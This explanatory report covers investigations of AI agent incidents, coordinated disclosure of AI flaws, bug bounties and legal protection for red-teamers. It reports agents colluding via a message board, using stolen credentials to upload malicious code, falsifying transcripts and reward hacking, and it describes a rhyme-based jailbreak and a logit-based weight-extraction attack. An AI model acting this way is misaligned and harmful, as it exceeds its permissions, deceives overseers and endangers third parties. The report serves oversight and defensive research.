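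GPT-5.6 Sol was a poor choice of reader in one respect, because it was the other model involved in the attack. Copies of it made up about 5% of the agents.

The AI reader made ordinary mistakes, such as leaving a lot of data out of a chart and inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen login details to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, and the AI reader's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second AI reader to review the case, it wrote that the first reader might have made the behaviour sound too concerning.

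The investigators checked samples by hand and rewrote their instructions, which helped somewhat. They could test some of the work against known facts. For example, they compared their estimated times for 20 actions with exact times from OpenAI, and the estimates were within a few minutes. They had no comparable test of whether GPT-5.6 Sol was honest, and acknowledged they might not have noticed if it had lied.

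The figures for the scale of the attack are fairly safe from this problem because the board provides a separate record. The findings on motives and deception depend much more on the AI's interpretation, so the claim that agents rarely tried to deceive people deserves the most caution.

An AI search can also miss evidence when it isn't given all the relevant files. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts that found three cases of Claude models breaking into real systems during tests. While gathering material METR had requested, staff discovered that the scan had left out a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth case. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no further cases as serious.

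### Whether the investigation was independent

Some critics objected to calling the report independent. OpenAI had chosen the dates, agreed to only seven questions and kept the power to redact. It had also supplied the computing and could decline to invite the same people next time. They complained that OpenAI got the good publicity of an outside investigation without the full scrutiny. One wanted access like that of the US National Transportation Safety Board, a government agency that can investigate plane crashes without the airline's permission.

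The investigators conceded part of this, writing that they were aware of the risk of discouraging companies from admitting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They also changed the report's emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but stood by its substantive claims.

They thought the exercise set "an excellent precedent". OpenAI had admitted them while its own inquiry was still under way, let them speak to nine researchers in some depth, and provided more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. When they pointed out gaps in the data, it invited them back instead of ending the exercise after the first two days, which suggests it wanted more than a favourable report.

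The critics are right that OpenAI controlled the scope. They have a weaker case that it controlled the conclusions, because the report contains unflattering findings and notes where OpenAI made cuts. OpenAI allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so the investigators paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. They said the report notes every other cut OpenAI made that was important to their conclusions. But the precedent could also work against future investigators, since another company could offer the same narrow terms and call them standard.

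### OpenAI's own report

OpenAI, which had seen the investigators' drafts, published a technical report on the same day. The investigators had not seen that report and did not check its claims.

| Subject | Outside investigators | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the behaviour | Only one earlier transcript, from June | Agents began leaving messages for one another in May |
| Main motive | Learning how the scoring worked | Finding solutions to the tasks |
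| Falsified transcripts | At least 96 | No observed effect on the logs its graders or monitors see |
| Causes in training | Out of scope | Training sometimes rewarded similar behaviour |
| OpenAI's response | Out of scope | Early signals could have led to faster action |

The disagreement about motives may be smaller than it looks, because the investigators thought the two motives often overlapped. An agent might want another agent's transcript either to copy the solution or to see how the software had scored it. The difference still matters for prevention, because removing solutions from the internet would not discourage an agent that wanted to study the scoring.

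The statements about falsified transcripts are harder to reconcile. OpenAI may have meant that agents never changed its logs after the fact, and the investigators saw no instance of this. But the transcripts OpenAI gave them contained false entries that would have misled anyone relying on them about what the agents had done.

OpenAI's report reveals most about the warnings the company missed. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, an alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were again using a message board, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, staff found that someone or something had taken administrator-level control of the system the agents were using. They took the system offline, and hacking tests resumed two days later. The leaders responsible for incident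 response had not understood the significance of the message board.

This account is more damaging than much of what the outsiders found, which is a reason to believe it. But no outsider checked whether the list of missed warnings was complete, or why staff let the June run continue.

OpenAI also investigated the causes. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. This is good evidence that impossible tasks drove agents to cheat. OpenAI found that cheating and attempts to probe computer systems had become more common during training that contributed to the research model. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent broke into the place where OpenAI kept the original, copied it and received a reward.

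These examples show that training could have taught the model to break rules, but not how much each part of the training contributed. OpenAI ran some experiments of the kind the outsiders could not. In early tests, a model's tendency to attack systems outside the task could fall by a factor of more than 100 when it had the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products. An outside group should try to reproduce this result.

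### METR's proposal for routine investigations

METR had called for much deeper investigations before its staff went into OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to keep systematic records of incidents in which agents act against their developers' or users' intentions. METR had documented 44 such incidents in its Frontier Risk Report. It also wants independent researchers to lead the investigations of the most serious incidents, or at least review them in depth.

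Such an investigation would first establish what happened, including whether the agents colluded, deceived people or might have gone further. It would then try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the company's planned fixes would remove the cause. Investigators would need to:

- run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour
- read complete transcripts, or use the environments in which the agents worked
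- interview staff
- search the training data for similar incidents

METR also suggests ablation tests, in which researchers leave out part of the training data and see whether the resulting model still misbehaves. These tests would provide much stronger evidence than OpenAI's finding that cheating increased during training. But repeating even part of a large training run can be expensive, so researchers would probably have to start with smaller models, which might behave differently.

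METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. The August investigation was closer to the narrower kind. Six of its seven questions resembled ones METR had proposed, but it did not examine the wider pattern, how willing the agents were to do worse, or how the behaviour arose in training.

In a second incident, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 test runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The UK institute published its own report alongside Anthropic's. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested. They disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved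 training or because they recognised the test. Publishing both reports let readers see the disagreement, but settling it would require further experiments, such as suppressing the newer models' awareness of being tested.

### A better design

Investigators should first get the simplest complete set of records and check it for gaps before interpreting it. In early August, the investigators offered to continue with limited data if they could describe its gaps. OpenAI accepted because collecting more would take time, but the investigators ended up needing the larger set anyway. Agents' actions should also go into a log that the agents cannot reach or change, so that investigators can check the transcripts against it.

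The company should preserve the model in a form that allows experiments. If the model is too dangerous to hand over, company staff could run the investigators' tests on an isolated machine. For example, they could give 100 agents impossible tasks and another 100 solvable ones, provide both groups with the same fake message board, and count how many in each group try to join an attack. They could then repeat the test without messages from other agents.

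At least two AI models should read the evidence, including one from a different developer that played no part in the incident. To measure each model's reliability, investigators could mix in transcripts where they already know what happened. If a model finds 40 of 50 planted deceptions, it probably misses about a fifth of similar ones. A good score would not guarantee that the model was honest, since it might recognise the planted cases, but it would be better than no measurement.

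The investigators should be able to add questions and extend the period under review when the evidence warrants it. In this case, they would have gone back to May and asked why staff had let the June run continue. They should also tell readers what kinds of evidence are missing from the public report. In its November assessment of Anthropic, METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

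Investigators whom a company invites in can only go as far as the company allows. Painter (2026), METR's president, stressed in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have done. He was addressing a subcommittee of the Senate, which can subpoena records, a power METR lacks. A permanent investigative agency could combine subpoena power with technical expertise.

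Until one exists, companies could agree on terms with investigators before anything goes wrong. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident on 21 July and reached its agreement with investigators eight days later, after it had locked away the main model. If the agreement had already been in place, investigators could have started at once and asked OpenAI to keep a copy of the model available for experiments. They could have published the basic facts within weeks and continued looking for the cause.

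## Reporting a flaw to the developers it affects

Unlike investigators who work inside a company, someone who finds a flaw while using a public chatbot has no agreement about what they can examine and publish. They can still follow coordinated disclosure, the software custom of telling those who can fix a flaw before publishing it. The steps work for AI with some changes.

### The procedure

Suppose a quiz chatbot has instructions to keep each answer secret until the player guesses it. A researcher notices that it often reveals the answer when a player asks for a hint in rhyme. This flaw is harmless, but it works like a jailbreak because a change of wording gets the model to break a rule.

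1. Confirm the flaw. The researcher repeats the request in a new conversation, where nothing said earlier can affect the reply, and asks a colleague to try it too. They save the exact messages, the settings, the model version and the times.
2. Measure how often it works. The researcher asks for a rhyming hint 200 times, and the chatbot gives away the answer 62 times, or 31%. With 200 ordinary hints it does so once, so the rhyme makes the difference.
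3. Write the report, with enough detail for a stranger to repeat the test.
4. Find every affected developer. The quiz company may have built its chatbot on another company's model, in which case both need to know. The researcher also tries the request on other developers' models.
5. Agree on a date. The researcher proposes one publication date to all the companies and asks each what it will count as a fix.
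6. Check the fix. The researcher repeats the 200 requests, tries other wordplay, and asks for some innocent rhymes to see whether the company has blocked those as well.
7. Publish on the agreed date. How much technical detail to include is a separate decision.

Researchers should use only their own accounts and stop testing once they have enough evidence, since a company's promise not to sue or ban them usually depends on their following rules like these.

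### What goes in the report

In 2025, 34 authors from machine learning, law, security and other fields proposed a standard AI Flaw Report. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, by Longpre and Appel, summarises what the report contains. The table below applies this to the quiz chatbot.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| System | Quiz chatbot, web version, built on the invented model Larch 3 |
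| Time | First seen 2 March, tested 3 to 5 March |
| Description | Reveals answers it has instructions to withhold when a player asks for a rhyming hint |
| How to reproduce | Start a new game, ask for a hint as a rhyming couplet, and compare the reply with the answer |
| Policy violated | The developer's rule that the model follows a business's instructions |
| Frequency | 62 of 200 attempts (95% confidence interval 25% to 37%), against 1 of 200 for ordinary hints |
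| Tags for setting priorities | Low severity, no known harm, needs no skill, also affects one other developer's model |

Reporters should include details that many forms do not request. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts, including staff of the main developers. The developers wanted to know the model's version, where the user was, and whether the user reached the model through a website, an API or another company's product. Most forms request only the model's name or leave a blank box for the rest. Recipients also said they need to know whether a flaw is already public, but only two of the 12 forms include that question.

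A report should never include child sexual abuse material, even as evidence, because possessing or sending it may be a crime. The reporter should instead contact the authorities that handle such material.

### Where software practice needs changing

In *Coordinated Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) described the reporting of harm from AI as still ad hoc. But AI developers cannot simply copy the process used to report software flaws.

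A software bug usually appears every time someone repeats the right steps, but a model may reply differently each time. If the quiz company tries the rhyming request once, it has a 69% chance of seeing nothing wrong. With five tries, it has an 84% chance of seeing the flaw at least once. Reports should therefore give the number of attempts and successes, and the company should make at least as many attempts before closing the case. A fix also needs repeated testing. Even if the chatbot keeps the secret 200 times in a row, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.5%.

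Some companies set a minimum success rate for reported attacks. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, launched in March (OpenAI, 2026), covers prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text, for example on a web page, that takes control of a user's AI agent. To qualify, the attack must work at least 50% of the time. This rule screens out flukes, but an attack that works on 10% of 10,000 users still has 1,000 victims. A better threshold would account for how many chances an attacker gets.

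Many AI flaws also fall outside what companies consider security. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) studied 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting flaws and only 18% mentioned AI problems in their policies. Eight policies excluded jailbreaks and three accepted them. Google excluded them on the grounds that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing all of them may be impossible. The first reason is poor when the user asks how to make a weapon, because the victims would be other people. A reporter would do better to look for a separate safety channel and describe the harm and the broken policy than to argue that the flaw is a security bug.

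Fixes are often partial. In June 2026, Amazon researchers got Claude Fable 5 past its filters and had it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks their technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding. The reporter and the developer should therefore agree on acceptable rates of attack success and false alarms before work on a fix begins. If a full fix requires retraining the model, they can set an early date for a temporary filter and a later one for the full fix. The reporter should then test variations of the attack, because a filter may recognise only the wording in the report.

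No fix for an open-weight model reaches everyone, because people can keep using the copies they have downloaded. Public disclosure therefore cannot wait until every copy is safe. The reporter should include hosting platforms and businesses known to run the model among the first recipients, so that they can add their own filters during the waiting period.

One flaw may affect many companies. Longpre and Appel call such flaws transferable. Companies that receive reports rarely pass them on to competitors, so a reporter who tells only one company leaves the others exposed. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, who developed a shared reporting tool, estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026) that telling a dozen organisations could take a day or more of filling in forms. It is still better to notify all the affected companies on the same day and give them the same deadline.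 If one asks for more time, a neutral coordinator should decide whether to grant it, because the slowest company could otherwise delay publication indefinitely.

### The 2024 parameter-recovery case

The procedure worked well when researchers found a way to recover some of the weights of commercial models by sending them ordinary queries. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes the attack, which exploits the last step of a language model's calculation.

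In that step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, which determines how likely the token is to come next. The last layer calculates the scores, *z*, by multiplying its table of weights, *W*, by a much shorter list of numbers, *g*, so *z* = *Wg*. A model might have 100,000 tokens in its vocabulary but only 2,048 numbers in *g*. The length of *g* is the model's width, which gives a rough idea of its overall size.

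Every list of scores is a combination of the same 2,048 columns of *W*. Once an attacker has 2,048 independent lists, each new one is a combination of those. The attacker can therefore find the width by collecting many lists and counting how many are independent. The attacker can also recover *W* itself from the lists, except that its columns are mixed together in a way the attacker cannot undo.

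OpenAI's API showed only the probabilities of the five likeliest tokens, not the full list of scores, but it let users raise the scores of tokens they chose. The researchers pushed four tokens at a time into the top five, compared them with the same fifth token each time, and repeated this across the vocabulary.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
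|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI gave permission before the researchers extracted any weights, and it confirmed that their results were correct. The researchers did not extract the last layer of the three newer models, to protect the weights. At OpenAI's request, they left out the widths of the GPT-3.5 models, and they deleted the data from the attack.

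The team's blog post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), gives the timeline. The researchers had thought of the method in 2020 but realised only in October 2023 that it would work on commercial APIs. They built a working attack in November. In December they notified every service they knew to be vulnerable, and several others in case a variant of the attack worked on them. They waited the customary 90 days. Google changed its API after that period, OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024, and the researchers published the same month.

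Both companies restricted queries that adjust the scores and also show the probabilities. The attack still works without this combination, but it costs about ten times as much. The restriction also took a useful combination of features away from honest customers. Anthropic had never let users adjust the scores, so its models were not vulnerable.

Most people who report a flaw would have a harder time. Most of these researchers worked at Google DeepMind and one worked at OpenAI, so they had no trouble reaching the right people. The companies could also reduce the problem without retraining a model. The flaw was less secret than it seemed, because another team independently discovered it at around the same time.

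The researchers saw no obvious way to extend the attack to a second layer. Companies have since become fairly welcoming to reports of model extraction. Piao and colleagues found that nine of the ten policies that mentioned it accepted such reports. Google said it accepted them because models contain sensitive intellectual property. The contrast with jailbreaks suggests that companies are more willing to hear about threats to their property than about threats to the public, although extraction is also easier to confirm and often easier to fix.

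### Company channels in 2026

A bug bounty program pays people who report flaws. Companies often run these programs through platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which pass reports to the company and handle payment. The main programs differ in what they accept and in whether the finder must sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA).

| Channel | Accepts | Payment | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|
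| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Hijacked agents, leaks of company secrets, and ways round account restrictions, but not jailbreaks | Up to $7,500 | Much the same rules as OpenAI's security bounty |
| OpenAI Bio Bounty | Universal jailbreaks concerning biology, from approved applicants | $50,000 for a full success | NDA covering prompts, replies and findings |
| Anthropic Model Safety Bug Bounty | Universal jailbreaks, from approved applicants | Yes | NDA that covers even fixed flaws |
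| Anthropic cyber jailbreak program | Ways past Fable 5's cybersecurity filters, from anyone | None | No NDA, and the finder may tell other affected companies |
| Google feedback buttons | Any bad reply in a Google product | None | No NDA |

OpenAI pays up to $7,500 for serious, consistently reproducible flaws, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. Its newer biology program offered $25,000 in April for the first prompt that got GPT-5.5 to answer five biosafety questions, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026). In July, OpenAI doubled the reward and made the program permanent (OpenAI, 2026).

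In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) drew on their experience to criticise these arrangements in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. Barton-Cooper has found universal jailbreaks in several companies' models, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers and governments.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave first complain that many companies offer nowhere to report a jailbreak. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI (then xAI) about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Google's feedback buttons let a user flag a bad reply but not explain the method that produced it. They also suggest that companies may avoid acknowledging reports because a record of a known danger could help someone sue them. That motive is plausible, but the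 lack of a personal reply could equally mean that nobody was reading the inbox.

The claim that a researcher outside the bounty programs has nowhere safe to report a jailbreak concerning weapons is slightly overstated, because Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting*, an undated help page, has a form for universal jailbreaks on biological threats. Anthropic's channels are still confusing. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* gives the user safety team's email address for reporting jailbreaks, while a version of the policy on HackerOne gave a different address.

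The second complaint is that NDAs restrict too much. A company has good reason to keep a working attack secret until it has a fix, but Anthropic's agreement bars participants from discussing even fixed jailbreaks without its consent, and neither company's terms clearly allow a finder to warn other developers. If a flaw also affects other companies' models, a finder who accepts the money may have to leave those companies' users exposed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want NDAs to cover prompts and harmful replies, but to let researchers warn governments and other affected developers and, after a fix, describe their work in general terms.

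They also object that companies grade the seriousness of jailbreaks in their own products, often by unpublished rules. In the Amazon case, Anthropic judged the jailbreak minor because weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, but the US government had responded to it with export controls on the model. Government testers later agreed that Fable's safeguards were very strong, but Anthropic still had an urgent interest in getting its product back online when it graded the jailbreak.

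Some companies had already started to respond to such concerns. After the export controls, Anthropic opened its cyber jailbreak program, announced a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock, and began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Google, however, has said that disclosure programs are the wrong remedy for jailbreaks because fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several fields. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples. Even if Google is right about how long fixes take, it would still benefit from knowing the jailbreak method.

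The draft scale runs from 0 to 4. Anthropic proposes setting the level by adding up scores for how much a jailbreak helps an attacker, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it, and how easily someone could find it. Reviewers can raise the resulting level, for instance if no fix is likely soon, but they can't lower it. A jailbreak that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can score zero for ease of discovery, while one already posted online gets the maximum. Scoring discovery this way is sensible for deciding how fast to act, but it would be a bad basis for payment because researchers would earn less for keeping a jailbreak confidential.

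### A central clearing house

Longpre and Appel proposed a Disclosure Coordination Center that would receive each report once and send it to everyone who could help, including developers, hosting services, app makers and government agencies. It would also set the publication date for sensitive flaws and help settle requests for more time. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a similar body to grade jailbreaks, pay the people who find them from a fund the companies supply, and publish how long each company takes to fix them.

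Software security has had such a coordinator since 1988, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. It takes reports that no single company can suppress, arranges fixes among the affected companies and publishes advisories.

FLARE-AI, released as a demo in July 2026, is a step towards something similar for AI. A reporter first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the last answer is yes, the tool stops the report and shows guidance on whom to contact. Otherwise the reporter fills in at least six fields and as many as 30, depending on the answers. The tool then produces a report that computers can read and suggests recipients based on the systems named in it.

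At its launch, only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly. CERT/CC is one of the recipients. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, CERT/CC's experts will review each report and contact affected developers if necessary. They can also assign a CVE number, which identifies the flaw in the standard public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

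A clearing house's collection of working attacks would be a tempting target for thieves. FLARE-AI avoids this by not storing reports centrally, but a body that grades jailbreaks and checks repairs would have to keep some details. If companies fund the clearing house, it will also need protection from their influence, as outside reviewers do. The larger obstacle is that companies do not have to join or act on the reports they receive. A voluntary clearing house would still save reporters a lot of work, and publishing repair times would put some pressure on slow companies.

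### Whether 90 days still makes sense

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, popularised the 90-day wait. According to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, the security researcher Himanshu Anand argues that the assumptions behind this wait no longer hold, including that whoever finds a flaw is probably the only person who knows about it. If AI gives someone else a 20% chance of finding the same flaw each month, the chance over three months is about 49%. Anand wants companies to patch every critical flaw immediately.

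Repair has not kept up with discovery. While Anthropic was checking and reporting one flaw in Firefox, Claude found 50 more inputs that crashed the browser. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of them, or about 12%. Some of the reports were recent, so that figure will understate how many get fixed. Even when AI writes a patch, people still have to check and install it. Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes an article that calls for investment in automated repair and large-scale coordination of patches.

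Anthropic has shortened its deadlines for disclosing flaws in other people's software. In June, VulnCheck criticised the company for leaving ten findings unpublished after its 90-day deadline had passed. Anthropic's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* now sets a target of publishing the more serious flaws after 30 days and the rest after 45, or once a patch is out. This is hard to reconcile with its model safety bounty, which requires participants to keep flaws in Anthropic's own models confidential indefinitely.

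Ninety days is usually too long to give a developer to fix a flaw in a model that runs only on the developer's servers. The developer can protect every user at once, and attackers get no patch to study. Anthropic had its new filter for Fable ready less than three weeks after the export controls, though it was under unusual pressure. Google and OpenAI took about 90 days to change their APIs in 2024, but they may not have needed that long.

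A 30-day deadline would be a reasonable starting point when a filter or an API change would solve most of the problem. If the model needs retraining, 90 days is still sensible, provided the company puts a temporary block in place within the first 30. When attackers are already using a flaw, the reporter should notify every affected company at once and ask for a temporary block within days. With open-weight models, the deadline should depend on how quickly the main hosts can add filters, and the reporter may have to keep the working attack method private long after publishing the warning.

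## Legal protection for uninvited researchers

A researcher who reports a jailbreak usually also admits to breaking the developer's rules. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others prohibited bypassing a model's safeguards, even for research. A company could respond by closing the researcher's account or suing. There is good evidence that companies close accounts, but much less evidence that they sue.

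### Account bans

Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so readers cannot judge whether the suspensions were fair.

In one public case, the artist Reid Southen, working with the AI critic Gary Marcus, found that the image generator Midjourney had what they called a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or explanation. Suspensions without refunds can cost a researcher hundreds of dollars, and opening a new account is difficult when the company also bans credit cards and email addresses. Southen is one of the paper's 23 authors, so this is first-hand evidence from someone with a grievance.

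The threat of a ban also affects what researchers study and how they share it. In informal discussions, Longpre and colleagues heard of people choosing to test milder attacks or sharing results only with close contacts. They acknowledge that their sample leaves out anyone too worried to start, so they cannot tell how much research never happened.

### Contract claims and computer-access law

Breaking the terms of service can also give a company grounds to sue for breach of contract. Midjourney added a warning to users who knowingly infringe copyright and cost it money: "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". Other terms are broader. Longpre and Appel point out that bans on "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection" can deter ordinary testing. For example, someone who uses a script to send a chatbot 2,000 job applications, changing only the names to look for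 bias, is arguably collecting data automatically.

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is a more serious worry because it carries criminal penalties. It also lets companies sue people who enter a computer without authorisation or exceed their authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled for a police officer who had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was entitled to use. A customer who sends forbidden prompts from their own account seems to be in a similar position, but the Court left open whether limits on access that exist only in a contract or policy count under the Act. NTIA noted in 2024 that the ruling had not fully dispelled researchers' fears.

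In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The policy does not stop companies from suing, and HackerOne (2025) warned that it does not explicitly cover AI testing for harms other than security flaws. A researcher who tests an AI model for bias in hiring advice is therefore less clearly protected than one who looks for a flaw that could expose passwords.

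Software researchers have faced legal threats and lawsuits under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The closest AI example that Longpre and colleagues give is OpenAI's response to a copyright suit by the *New York Times*. OpenAI tried to get claims dismissed by alleging that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. It was defending itself against a large lawsuit, so this is weak evidence of how it would treat someone who reports a flaw privately.

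### The 2024 proposal for two safe harbours

Longpre and colleagues asked developers to make two promises to good-faith researchers. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support, according to Stanford HAI.

Under a legal safe harbour, an AI company would promise not to sue the researcher, treat the research as authorised under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and waive any terms of service that forbid it. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would state publicly that the research was in good faith. The promise would cover research into security flaws and into every kind of behaviour that the usage policy prohibits, including hate speech and misinformation.

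Legal protection would not stop a company from banning a researcher, and a researcher who has lost access to the model cannot finish the work. Longpre and colleagues therefore also proposed a technical safe harbour, in which the company makes reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, offers an appeal and restores any account it has wrongly suspended. The company would also promise not to restrict research merely because the results might hurt its interests.

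Both promises depend on who decides what counts as good faith. In 2024 Anthropic and Meta reserved "final and sole discretion" over that decision, so a company embarrassed by a paper could withdraw the protection by declaring that its author acted in bad faith. Longpre and colleagues wanted the decision to rest on the researcher's conduct, which the researcher would have to be able to justify in court. Longpre and Appel later proposed that a company should take legal action only if it has evidence that the researcher broke its published rules. That is better for researchers because the company would need specific evidence, such as a log showing that the researcher copied another customer's data.

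Disputes over accounts need to be resolved faster than courts can resolve them. Universities, government bodies or non-profits could approve researchers in advance and give them access through the organisation's own API keys. The company could trace any misuse to the organisation, which would be responsible for it. The University of Michigan has already acted as an intermediary for research on Meta's social media data. But an organisation responsible for misuse may prefer cautious projects by people it knows, and an independent artist like Southen might not find a sponsor. Researchers without a sponsor would still need an independent appeals process.

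The proposal would leave a lot of conduct forbidden. Researchers would have to:

- test only the systems the company has listed
- report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days
- avoid disrupting the service, destroying data or harming users
- stop if they come across other people's data, report it at once and delete their copies

A company cannot exempt researchers from criminal law. In some countries it is illegal to knowingly make a model produce certain content, especially images and video, even to test a safeguard. Longpre and colleagues want governments to provide guidance and, where appropriate, legal protection for such testing.

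### The Copyright Office's decision

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids bypassing technical measures, such as encryption, that control access to copyrighted works. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the advice of the US Copyright Office. One already covers good-faith security research. In 2023 a petitioner requested another exemption for research into bias in generative AI, and the Justice Department supported protecting such work.

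The Librarian of Congress refused the proposed exemption for AI security research in October 2024. HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* says one reason was a lack of evidence that section 1201 significantly deterred this research. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports that the Copyright Office considered terms of service and safety rules, rather than access controls, to be researchers' main obstacles. The Office called section 1201 "ill-suited to address fundamental policy issues with new technologies" (Ritti 2024, *US Copyright Office adds three classes of temporary exemptions*) and left the matter to Congress or other agencies.

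Despite the refusal, the Office clarified that prompt injection, jailbreaking and bypassing rate limits do not violate section 1201, according to *Advocacy and Activism*, a list of policy work on the website disclose.io. Someone who only rewords a request therefore faces little legal risk under section 1201, although a court could disagree with the Office. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* cautions that breaking encryption or other digital locks probably remains illegal for independent AI research with no security purpose. The clarification also doesn't protect researchers from breach-of-contract claims or account bans.

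In the round now under way, the U.S. Copyright Office said on 28 October 2026 that it intended to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*). *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026) confirms that the renewals include security research. The new or contested proposals it names concern captioning, disc playback, smart TVs, video games and repair. The Office also confirmed that an existing exemption lets academic researchers at non-profit institutions bypass locks to compile AI training data, so the law is clearer for some people who build models than for some who test them.

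The comment period closes in March 2027, and renewed exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. Petitions for new exemptions were due by 24 August 2026, so anyone who missed that date will probably have to wait for the following round.

### What developers promise

In January 2026 HackerOne published its *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, which any company can adopt. It covers tests for any "flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", which is broad enough to include safety and bias. A company that adopts it promises not to sue or report the researcher, even for bypassing technical protections. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* names no leading AI developer that had adopted it.

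The table compares that text with developers' policies. The 2024 entries come from Longpre and colleagues' survey, and the companies may have changed their terms since then.

| Policy | Research covered | Protection for the account | Silence required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Security flaws (January 2026) | No appeals process found (March 2024) | Researcher must coordinate the timing of publication (January 2026) |
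| OpenAI | Security and "academic model safety research", with unclear limits (March 2024) | Appeals process, but no full protection (March 2024) | NDA for the biology bounty (2026) |
| Google | No legal safe harbour found (March 2024) | Explains enforcement, but no appeals process found (March 2024) | No NDA for feedback buttons (2026) |
| Meta | Security only, with Meta judging good faith (March 2024) | No appeals process found (March 2024) | Not surveyed |
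| HackerOne's text | Security, safety and bias (January 2026) | No explicit promise (January 2026) | Findings must go to the company, with no rule on publication (January 2026) |

OpenAI added academic safety research to its policy after reading an early draft of the 2024 proposal, so outside pressure can change these policies. But none of the entries guarantees that researchers will keep their accounts. Even HackerOne's text, which comes closest to the legal safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues wanted, would let a company that adopted it ban every researcher who relied on it.

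A developer may also accept reports of problems that its promise of legal protection does not cover. Anthropic has an email address for reporting jailbreaks, but the policy CyberScoop describes defines good-faith research as looking for vulnerabilities in information systems. Researchers therefore can't assume that an invitation to report a problem also permits them to look for it.

Some companies prefer to choose their testers. OpenAI has a network of vetted outside red-teamers and decides which projects to offer them. Some may work only five to ten hours a year. These testers have permission, but the arrangement does not help researchers with questions that OpenAI has not thought of or would rather not pay to answer.

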